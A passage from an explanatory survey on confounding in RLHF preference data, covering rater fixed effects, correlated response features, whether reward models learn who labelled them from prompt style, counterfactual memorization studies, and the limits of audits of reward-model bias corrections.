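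De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille propose an estimator that avoids negative weights. In this small example, an analyst could keep only the first comparison, which correctly gives +1 for Ana in batch 2.

### Less signal and the same noise

Subtracting each group's average removes real differences in quality between groups, along with differences in leniency or difficulty. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 across a dataset, with 0.75 between prompts and 0.25 between responses to the same prompt, and raters' errors add a variance of 0.5. Quality then accounts for 1 / 1.5 = 67 percent of the variance in raw ratings. In the difference between two ratings for the same prompt, quality has a variance of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and error has a variance of 2 × 0.5 = 1, so quality accounts for only 33 percent.

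Averaging four independent ratings of each response would restore the share to 67 percent, at four times the price. More ratings can't restore the differences between prompts, which mattered for filtering in the Poolwise experiments.

Adjusting for rater when it isn't necessary also reduces precision. If Ana and Ben had been equally lenient and had valued detail equally, an analyst could have pooled their 200 ratings. Because 30 percent of the rated responses were detailed, the variance of the estimate would have been σ² / (200 × 0.3 × 0.7) = σ²/42. Comparing within raters gives σ²/34, which is 24 percent larger.

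Errors in measuring features of the responses also shrink within-group estimates more than pooled ones. Suppose software scores each response for caution. The true variance of caution is 1, and the software's random errors add 0.1 to the variance of the scores. In a pooled analysis, these errors shrink the estimated effect of caution to 1 / 1.1 = 91 percent of its true size. But if each rater sees responses of similar caution, with a true variance of only 0.1, the within-rater estimate shrinks to 0.1 / 0.2 = 50 percent. An analyst who sees the effect fall by almost half after adjusting for raters may mistakenly attribute the drop to confounding instead of the software's errors.

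### Adjusting for a consequence of the response

If the response itself helped determine the group, within-group comparison can also create a bias that the raw data did not have.

Suppose a company sends every detailed response to a senior rater, along with every terse response that contains an error. A junior rater handles the remaining terse responses. One in five responses of each kind contains an error, and both raters give a 3 to responses with errors and a 6 to the others:

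| | Junior rater | Senior rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 80 ratings of 6 | 20 ratings of 3 | 5.4 |
| Detailed | None | 80 ratings of 6 and 20 of 3 | 5.4 |

Detailed and terse responses are equally good, and their overall averages show it. The only terse responses the company sent the senior rater were flawed ones. That rater gave them an average of 3 and gave detailed responses an average of 5.4. The junior rater saw only terse responses and so adds nothing to a within-rater comparison. A fixed effect for each rater therefore produces an advantage of 2.4 points for detail.

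Ignoring the rater isn't always safe either. If the senior rater is also stricter by 1 point, the averages become 5.2 for terse responses and 4.4 for detailed ones, which gives detailed responses a false disadvantage of 0.8. The company could solve both problems by having both raters score a random sample of responses before any routing. It could then measure the 1-point gap and add 1 point to all the senior rater's scores, which would bring both averages back to 5.4.

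Conversations raise the same problem because a reply influences the next prompt. If a terse first reply leaves out something important, the user has to ask for it. Comparing only conversations with the same second prompt excludes this drawback from an estimate of how the first reply affects satisfaction with the whole conversation. In their experiments with PRISM, Zhang and colleagues used only the first turn of each conversation, before the participant's choice of model could affect which responses came next.

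A useful test is whether the grouping existed before anyone wrote the response. A rater drawn at random passes this test, unlike one chosen after someone read the response. Passing the test alone does not justify adjusting for the grouping.

### Raters who are not in the data

A developer usually wants a reward model that works for people who have never labelled anything, and an estimate of one rater's leniency doesn't help with them. This matters little for preference pairs, where leniency cancels out and differences in taste matter more.

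Suppose the effect of detail varies between raters with a standard deviation of 1. HH-RLHF had 115 raters. Even if unlimited comparisons revealed the effect for each rater exactly, the average over 115 randomly chosen people would have a standard error of 1 / √115 = 0.09. An individual user would typically differ from that average by about 1, and paid raters are not a random sample of users.

Raj trained a reward model on PRISM pairs from 1,113 participants, and it predicted 64.0 percent of choices by 278 other participants. It predicted 68.3 percent of choices by the wider set of raters that Raj used to test PEBS, most of whom had supplied training pairs. The gap suggests that the model does worse on new raters, but part of it may arise because the model had already seen some of the wider set's pairs.

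Raj's adjustments still worked reasonably well on later ratings from raters who were already in the data. PEBS reduced the error by 7.55 percent when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, compared with 8.58 percent under a random split.

### An experiment on correlated features

Poor overlap can also affect the features of responses, as in the earlier example of completeness and succinctness.

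Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage with UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They created preference labels from a formula:

reward = 0.25 × truthfulness + 0.75 × instruction following

No human raters were involved, so differences between raters can't explain the results. The reward model received the text of each pair and the label, but not the two scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, and varied how strongly a response's lead in truthfulness correlated with its lead in instruction following. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on a shifted test that contained only conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better:

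| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, shifted test | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

A reward model can learn how to weigh two features against each other only from pairs in which each response leads on one of them. Suppose one response scores 5 for truthfulness and 3 for instruction following, and another scores 3 and 4. The formula gives them 3.5 and 3.75, so the second wins. A reward model that weighted both features equally would give them 4 and 3.5 and choose the first. If one response had led on both features, any positive weights would have ranked it first.

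Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, for bell-shaped gaps with equal variances, the share of conflicting pairs is:

share = 1/2 − arcsin(correlation) / π

The share of conflicting pairs is 50 percent at a correlation of 0, about 30 percent at 0.6, and 14 percent at 0.9. A higher correlation leaves less evidence for learning the weights, but overlap does not fail completely, because unlimited data would still contain enough conflicting pairs to learn them.

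The shifted test is harder in itself, since accuracy was 4.8 points lower on it even without any correlation in training. The fall along the bottom row shows the effect of the correlation itself. The two features have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so ordinary data lie close to the 0.6 column. A developer who tested only on similar data would see accuracy of about 68 percent and no sign of the problem.

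### An experiment on raters' objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment simulates the earlier example, in which raters who care about helpfulness write requests for assistance and raters who care about harmlessness write provocations. HH-RLHF has this structure. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels to it so that every pair had one for each objective, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose how often the objective matched the type of prompt. They built six training sets of 30,000 pairs, with matches rising from 50 percent, where prompt and objective are unrelated, to 100 percent, as in the original data.

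They trained three kinds of reward model. All of them received the rater's objective, but none received the type of prompt.

- **Base.** The objective is one more input, next to a numerical summary of the text.
- **Multihead.** A shared network converts the text into a set of features without using the objective. Two separate output layers, or heads, then turn these features into a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score.
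- **Adversarial.** This is the multihead model plus a second network, which tries to predict the objective from the shared features. Training adjusts the features to make this prediction fail, while still predicting the preferences.

The adversarial model relies on the link between objectives and prompts. A rater's objective can be inferred from the text only through the type of prompt, so features that predict the objective must contain information about prompt type. Removing this information makes the heads less likely to use prompt type to predict preferences.

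The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a rater concerned with helpfulness who judges replies to a provocation:

| Matched cases in training | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 59.6% | 58.4% | 56.7% | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Multihead | 62.9% | 62.4% | 60.6% | 58.6% | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| Adversarial | 63.7% | 63.0% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 53.5% |

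When 80 percent of cases matched, the multihead and adversarial models beat the base model by 1.9 and 4.6 points, respectively. When all cases matched, all three scored below 55 percent and the adversarial model came last. With no mismatched cases, the training data can't show whether a label followed from the objective or from the prompt, and no architecture can supply that information.

As the share of matched training cases increased from 50 to 100 percent, the adversarial model's accuracy rose from 66.3 to 68.4 percent on matched tests but fell from 63.7 to 53.5 percent on mismatched ones. A test set collected in the same way as the training data would therefore have made the reward model look better as the confounding got worse.

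The experiment gives the models each rater's objective, which real reward models seldom have. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring objectives from raters' explanations or from what is known about the raters. Community Alignment could be used to test the first idea, since annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of its comparisons.

### Choosing a remedy

Random assignment addresses the cause of the confounding, and even a little of it may help. In the HH-RLHF experiment, replacing a tenth of the matched cases with mismatched ones raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched cases from 53.5 to 58.9 percent, more than half of its gain from completely random pairing. The base model gained only 1 point from the same change, so the benefit depends on using a model that can exploit the extra cases. A developer whose users write their own prompts could send a tenth of the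 labelling tasks to people who did not write the prompts. However, these people may know less about the subject or misjudge what the prompt's writer wanted.

Assigning raters at random doesn't make the responses more varied. To do that, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional-leaning response rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a security-leaning one rose from 30 to 53 percent. They also used such responses to fine-tune models towards particular values, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred responses. The fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses did little better than chance, even when 21 different models had written the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a more controlled version, in which paired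 responses differ in only one feature.

Having several people judge the same pair separates differences in taste between raters from differences between prompts. If each pair has one rater and detailed answers win half of all comparisons, the raters could disagree about every pair, or they could all agree that half of the prompts call for detail. Having ten raters judge each pair would distinguish these two cases.

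Repeating labels on the same pair means the same budget covers fewer pairs. Suppose detailed answers win 50 percent of comparisons on average, and the true win rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 10,000 labels on 10,000 different pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.5 points. With ten labels on each of 1,000 pairs, it is about 0.8 points. A developer can limit this loss of precision by repeating labels for only some prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did.

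Shrinkage requires no extra labels. But for a rater like Cara, who never saw a terse response, it can only assume that detail affects her ratings as much as it does the average rater's. It also removes only part of a rater's leniency, so it works best after random assignment.

When nobody can collect new labels, the remaining option is to make narrower claims. An analyst can report that detail added 0.36 points to the scores given by raters who had judged both kinds of response, and leave open how much it added for other raters. Miller and colleagues recommend stating how many observations come from groups with variation and comparing those groups with the rest. Of the 35 economics papers they reviewed, a third reported this count and one paper made the comparison.

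Reweighting can sometimes support a broader claim, but it requires knowing which characteristics distinguish the missing raters. Demographic surveys may not be enough, since they explained little about how PRISM raters used the scale.

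## Evidence that reward models learn where their labels came from

Analysts can use rater IDs to adjust for differences between raters, but a reward model's input normally doesn't include them. Even without the IDs, when raters write their own prompts, the topic, spelling and phrasing of a prompt are clues to who judged the responses, and a reward model can learn to score responses differently depending on those clues.

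### From the prompt to the rater

Suppose Ana types in lower case without punctuation, while Ben writes full sentences. As before, Ana prefers a detailed answer to a terse one 27 percent of the time and Ben prefers it 88 percent of the time. If they label equally many pairs, a reward model that sees prompt x does best by predicting:

P(detailed answer wins) = P(Ana | x) × 0.27 + P(Ben | x) × 0.88

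| Prompt | Chance that Ana is the rater | Detailed answer wins | Score gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 50% | 57% | +0.30 |
| Lower case | 90% | 33% | −0.71 |
| Full sentences | 10% | 82% | +1.51 |

The reward model only has to learn that detail lowers an answer's score when the prompt is in lower case. It can learn this without representing Ana as a person, much as it learned different rules for code and essays when Ana labelled most of the code.

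The rule is useful if most people who type in lower case want short answers. If it reflects only Ana's taste, it is a shortcut, and strangers who type like her will get answers that suit her. The same can happen with whole populations. *PRISM-X* (2026) cites a comparison of datasets in which Reddit users preferred informal responses and PRISM participants disliked them. A reward model trained on both could learn to favour informality whenever a prompt reads like a Reddit post.

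A reward model can't learn leniency this way from preference pairs. Even if it could identify Ana's prompts with certainty, adding her leniency of +2 to the scores of both responses would leave the loss unchanged. With ratings, adding 2 points lowers the loss because it brings the predictions closer to Ana's scores. A reward model trained on ratings could therefore learn to give high scores to responses to lower-case prompts, and a developer who used it to filter a pool of responses would keep too many answers to Ana's prompts.

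#### How much a prompt reveals

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can be identified from their prompts. They converted conversations into numerical summaries and matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar one from a known user. In SWE-Chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, the method correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of about 30 known users. In WildChat, which contains general chatbot conversations, it did so for up to 10 percent of 500 to 1,500 known users. In both cases, it wrongly matched no more than 10 percent of users outside the known group.

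The researchers had removed usernames, repository names and file paths from SWE-Chat, but a developer who returns to the same project will still raise the same subjects. PRISM looks more like WildChat, with many users and a handful of conversations each. A reward model trained on PRISM would therefore probably recognise groups of similar people more easily than individuals. Its training would also encourage such recognition less, since it rewards only predicting preferences.

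#### The same response under different prompts

Reward models react to information about the user. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used three reward models to score one response to each of 127 questions under seven conditions with different user profiles. The profile explained 7 to 30 percent of the variance in scores, although the response to each question stayed the same. One reward model gave its highest scores when the profile described a distressed, vulnerable user, and another gave its lowest. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a reward model from the Skywork family scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person than when the prompt differed only in that person's race or gender.

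Both experiments mainly measure a prompt offset, which preference pairs leave undetermined, so it is unsurprising that reward models disagree about its direction. In the demographic experiment, the reward model also gave responses a bonus when it scored them under the version of the prompt for which a language model had written them, and this bonus can affect which response wins. Training a policy on such scores would encourage it to tailor its answers to the user's demographic group. These results don't show that the reward models learned these reactions from the identity of their raters, because the language models they were built on could already have contained the associations.

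### Four tests

Researchers can look for this route in four ways:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add rater IDs to the input | Knowing the rater helps to predict labels | Whether a model without IDs infers the rater |
| Predict the rater from the text | The text contains clues to the rater | Whether a reward model uses those clues |
| Hold out whole raters instead of random pairs | Accuracy is higher for raters seen in training | Whether the new raters are harder to predict |
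| Measure counterfactual memorization | Some labels are predictable only after training on them | Whether the cause is the rater, the response or noise |

For preference pairs, adding a rater ID can help only if the model can use it to change the weights on response features, because a constant added for each rater cancels when the two responses are compared. If the ID doesn't help even then, the reason could be that raters have similar tastes or that the prompt already reveals the rater.

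Raters are easiest to identify when they have written a lot of the text. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, a classifier correctly identified which of four annotators had written an explanation 41.9 percent of the time from a summary of the explanation's meaning, and 56.5 percent of the time after the researchers subtracted the content of the question. Chance was 25 percent. Topic can therefore make a rater harder to identify as well as easier, if several raters deal with the same topics.

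A reward model that learns only the average preferences of its training raters will do worse on new raters whose average preferences differ, so a lower score on new raters doesn't require the model to distinguish individual raters.

### Where the tests came from

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, applied the first three tests to the language-understanding datasets OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MNLI, using the language model BERT-base. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

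| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without IDs | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with IDs | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| F1 for recognising the most productive annotators | 0.8 for the top one | 0.76 to 0.91 | Below 0.5 |
| Change in accuracy on groups of five new annotators | −23.3 to −12.4 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

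F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses an annotator's examples or attributes someone else's examples to them. The last row compares each group of new annotators with a random split of the same size. Annotator IDs raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Some annotators may write harder questions, which would also lower accuracy on a split by annotator. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30 percent of a productive annotator's examples from the test set to the training set, and removed other training examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were only harder, training on a few of them should not have helped much. Accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for all five of the most productive annotators in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed in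 MNLI, which suggests that differences in difficulty explain most of the variation there.

These annotators wrote the examples. An OpenBookQA annotator wrote both the question and the wrong answers, so a habit such as making wrong answers shorter would reveal the right one. Most preference raters only choose between responses written by language models. Even in PRISM, where raters wrote the prompts, both responses share the same prompt, so a reward model can use it to predict the winner only by weighing some feature of the responses differently depending on the prompt. We should therefore expect weaker effects in preference data than the drops of 12 to 23 points in OpenBookQA.

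### Measuring what a reward model memorises

Verhoeven and colleagues used the fourth test on reward models. For each preference pair, they compared the average probability that reward models gave to the rater's actual choice with and without that pair in their training data:

counterfactual memorization = average probability when trained on the pair − average probability when the pair is held out

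If reward models give a pair's chosen response a probability of 0.9 when trained on that pair and 0.4 when trained without it, the pair's counterfactual memorization is 0.5. The models can predict the label only if they have seen it. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85 scores 0.05, because the models can learn to predict its label from other data.

The researchers built 25 training subsets each from PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs respectively, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on every subset. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. The researchers assigned whole users to subsets, so a subset that left out one pair left out everything from that user. They also made sure that no two users were missing together from more than three subsets.

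Next, they trained a small neural network to predict the results from 84 features of each response, such as length, emotion and refusal, together with the dataset's metadata. They then used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the features. The table gives the average size of each feature group's contribution. The three columns for each dataset come from separate networks, so the memorization column is not the difference between the other two.

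| Features | PRISM, trained on | PRISM, held out | PRISM, memorization | Community Alignment, trained on | Community Alignment, held out | Community Alignment, memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating model | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| User traits | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

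Length and complexity mattered more for held-out pairs than for training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorise exceptions in the training data but default to a rule that longer is better when scoring new responses.

Several design choices affect how far these results apply. The researchers trained for three epochs (passes through the data) to study memorization, although accuracy was best after one. It then fell from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community Alignment. Developers usually stop after one epoch, so their reward models should memorize less. The estimates are also noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. A smaller experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model produced nearly the same ranking of features, but Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

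Leaving out whole users also mixes two effects, since a reward model may do better on a pair because it was trained on that pair's label or on the user's other labels. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that differences between users are a minor concern because memorization varied much more among one user's pairs than between users. A third condition, training only on the user's other pairs, would separate the two effects. Suppose the average probability is 0.90 after training on a pair, 0.66 after training only on the user's other pairs, and 0.62 with no data from the user. Then 0.24 of the gain comes from memorizing the label and 0.04 from learning about the user.

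### The generating model

The model that wrote each response was the strongest predictor in PRISM. The reward models were not given the names of the 21 generating models, but they scored some models' responses higher than others', and their ranking of the models closely matched the participants' (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.85). The reward models did worst on held-out pairs in which a participant had rejected a response from a generally popular model. They did much better after training on such pairs.

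Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut based on style, but some of it may be a reasonable judgment of quality. If one model answers more accurately than another, its responses should usually win. None of the 84 features directly measures factual accuracy, so the generating model could be a proxy for it. By itself, the generating model explained only 2 percent of the variation in memorization, compared with 27 percent of the variation in how well the reward models predicted pairs they had trained on. Its large role in memorization therefore seems to depend on its combination with other features. Holding out all the responses from one generating model, as Verhoeven and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, would show how well a reward model judges a style absent from its training data.

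Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for sensitivity to style without relying on names. They asked how likely a particular language model m would be to write a given response, compared with other language models:

relative familiarity = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other models

If a response has a log-probability per byte of −0.50 under a Llama model and a median of −0.60 under the others, its relative familiarity is +0.10, and it reads a little more like the Llama model's own writing. The researchers calculated relative familiarity for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 responses and correlated it with the scores from five reward models.

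The average correlation was weak, with a magnitude between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. For some pairs of reward model and language model, it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to 4 to 16 percent of the variance in the ranking of responses. Fein and colleagues reduced the reward models' biases about length and expressions of uncertainty by removing a single direction from their internal state. They class sensitivity to model style as a bias that resists this correction because it is entangled with the content of responses.

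These correlations don't show where the sensitivity came from. They pool responses to different prompts, so they partly reflect prompts that suit one model and also have high offsets. A reward model may also favor certain styles because of the language model it was built on, not because of human labels. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher.

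### The second recruitment wave

Community Alignment has a single generating model, so differences in style between models can't play a role there. User traits were the second strongest predictor of memorization, mainly because of people whose education had ended at secondary school or earlier. Reward models predicted these users' choices much worse when the users were missing from the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English proficiency or choice of topics, but almost all of them came from a second recruitment wave, which Meta had used to reach people with less education:

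| | At most secondary school | Some further education | Degree or postgraduate study |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2% of users | 6% | 79% |
| Second wave | 13% | 1% | None |

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised an artefact of how the dataset was built. But education and recruitment wave nearly coincide, so there is almost none of the overlap needed to separate their effects. In a subset of about 770 users, 2 percent is only around 15 people. The difference could come from the second wave's timing or instructions, or from real differences in what less-educated users want, which a reward model should learn.

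The experiment's design also counts against the idea that the reward models identified the group. When Verhoeven and colleagues left out one user from the second wave, most of the others remained in the training data. If the group shared a taste and its prompts were distinctive, the reward models could have learned that taste from the remaining members and used it to predict the missing user's labels. Instead, they predicted those labels poorly. This fits a group whose prompts look like everyone else's but whose tastes differ, or one with unusually varied or noisy labels, which a model can memorise but not predict. Leaving out the entire second wave would help separate these explanations. If predictions for its members got even worse, the reward models must have been learning something the group had in common.

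### Individual raters

There is much less evidence about individual raters. The clearest published comparison is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6 percent (± 0.9) of choices by new raters and 72.4 percent (± 0.4) of choices by raters in their training set.

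Reward models do slightly better on familiar raters, by 2.8 points, but this gap doesn't show why. The model could have learned to identify individual raters, or it could equally have learned the average taste of the four training groups. Raj found a similar gap of about four points on PRISM, although the two groups of test pairs there were less comparable.

Several studies add information about raters to a reward model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that user-specific weights beat a single shared reward model on PRISM and one other dataset. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, these weights gave a 10 to 15 percent improvement on a measure of how well the model separates preferred from rejected responses. These results are hard to reconcile with the analysis by Eldagla and colleagues, who found no measurable benefit from personal weights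 on PRISM. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), researchers trained reward models with IDs for 21 and then 40 workers, and found that the models learned similar representations for some workers. They used these representations to group the workers, but did not test whether a model without IDs could tell the workers apart. For other subjective labelling tasks, *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites a study in which models given annotator IDs and labelling patterns did no better than a model given only the text.

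No published experiment appears to show a reward model trained without rater IDs both inferring a particular rater from a prompt and then applying that rater's preferences. The user traits in Verhoeven and colleagues' study come closest, but they describe groups. Their analysis could not distinguish two people with identical survey answers, even if the reward model could.

One reason for the gap is a lack of suitable data. HH-RLHF has no public rater IDs, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that detailed logs of which tasks went to which raters are often missing too. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset in which the same user rates several responses to a prompt on a numerical scale and fills in a survey about their preferences.

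Researchers could still use PRISM and Community Alignment to test directly whether a reward model uses a prompt's writing style to predict the rater's preferences. They could rewrite a new question in the styles of two raters with opposite tastes, keep the two responses the same, and check whether the gap between the responses' scores moves towards each rater's known preference. Rewriting the question in the styles of people outside the training data would show how much the scores depend on style in general. Community Alignment also offers a comparison, because its shared prompts came from the researchers and so contain no clues to the rater's writing style.

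### The limits of audit scores

A developer who finds a shortcut may try to remove it, then check the corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that scores from such an audit can't always show whether the correction worked. They distinguish four outcomes of training a policy on the corrected reward model instead of the original one:

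| | Other unwanted features don't change | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution of one bias for another |

The proof constructs four cases with the same audit data, reward model and correction. They differ only in the policy that training starts from. Any audit score is therefore the same in all four, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each response, but each case leads to a different outcome in the table.

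The starting policy matters because, as in the example of raters under strain, ideal RLHF training multiplies that policy's odds by exp(reward gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from it. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each unit of length and 0.5 points for each unit of confidence, and a developer removes the points for length. If both features follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in the starting policy's responses, and β is 1, training changes average confidence by:

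change = covariance of length and confidence × weight on length + weight on confidence

| Covariance in the starting policy | Change in confidence with the original reward | With the corrected reward | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

In the first row, longer responses tend to be less confident, so the reward for length had been keeping confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. The audit set has its own mix of responses, so it may not be enough to tell which row applies.

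Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty on length. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest level, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy fell from 56 to 41 percent on TriviaQA, which requires written answers to trivia questions, but did not change on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. It is less clear that optimizing for confidence caused the drop in accuracy, because a model penalized for length may also leave out reasoning or facts it needs.

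They also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all responses to a set of everyday prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. This pooled figure again hid a different pattern within prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

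Audits can still be useful, because the theorem shows only that they can't distinguish success from failure in some cases, not how common those cases are. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that adding responses from policies trained on the original and corrected reward models is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This requires knowing the responses' true quality and having a complete list of unwanted features, which nobody has in practice. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 earlier bias-correction studies they reviewed reported enough to establish success by their standard.

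A developer might correct a reward model to stop it from using prompt style as a clue to the rater. Showing that its scores no longer depend on lower-case letters in the original data would not be enough to show that the correction works, because the model could rely on topic or spelling instead. The developer would also need to train policies with the original and corrected reward models, give them the same questions written in several people's styles, and compare the answers.
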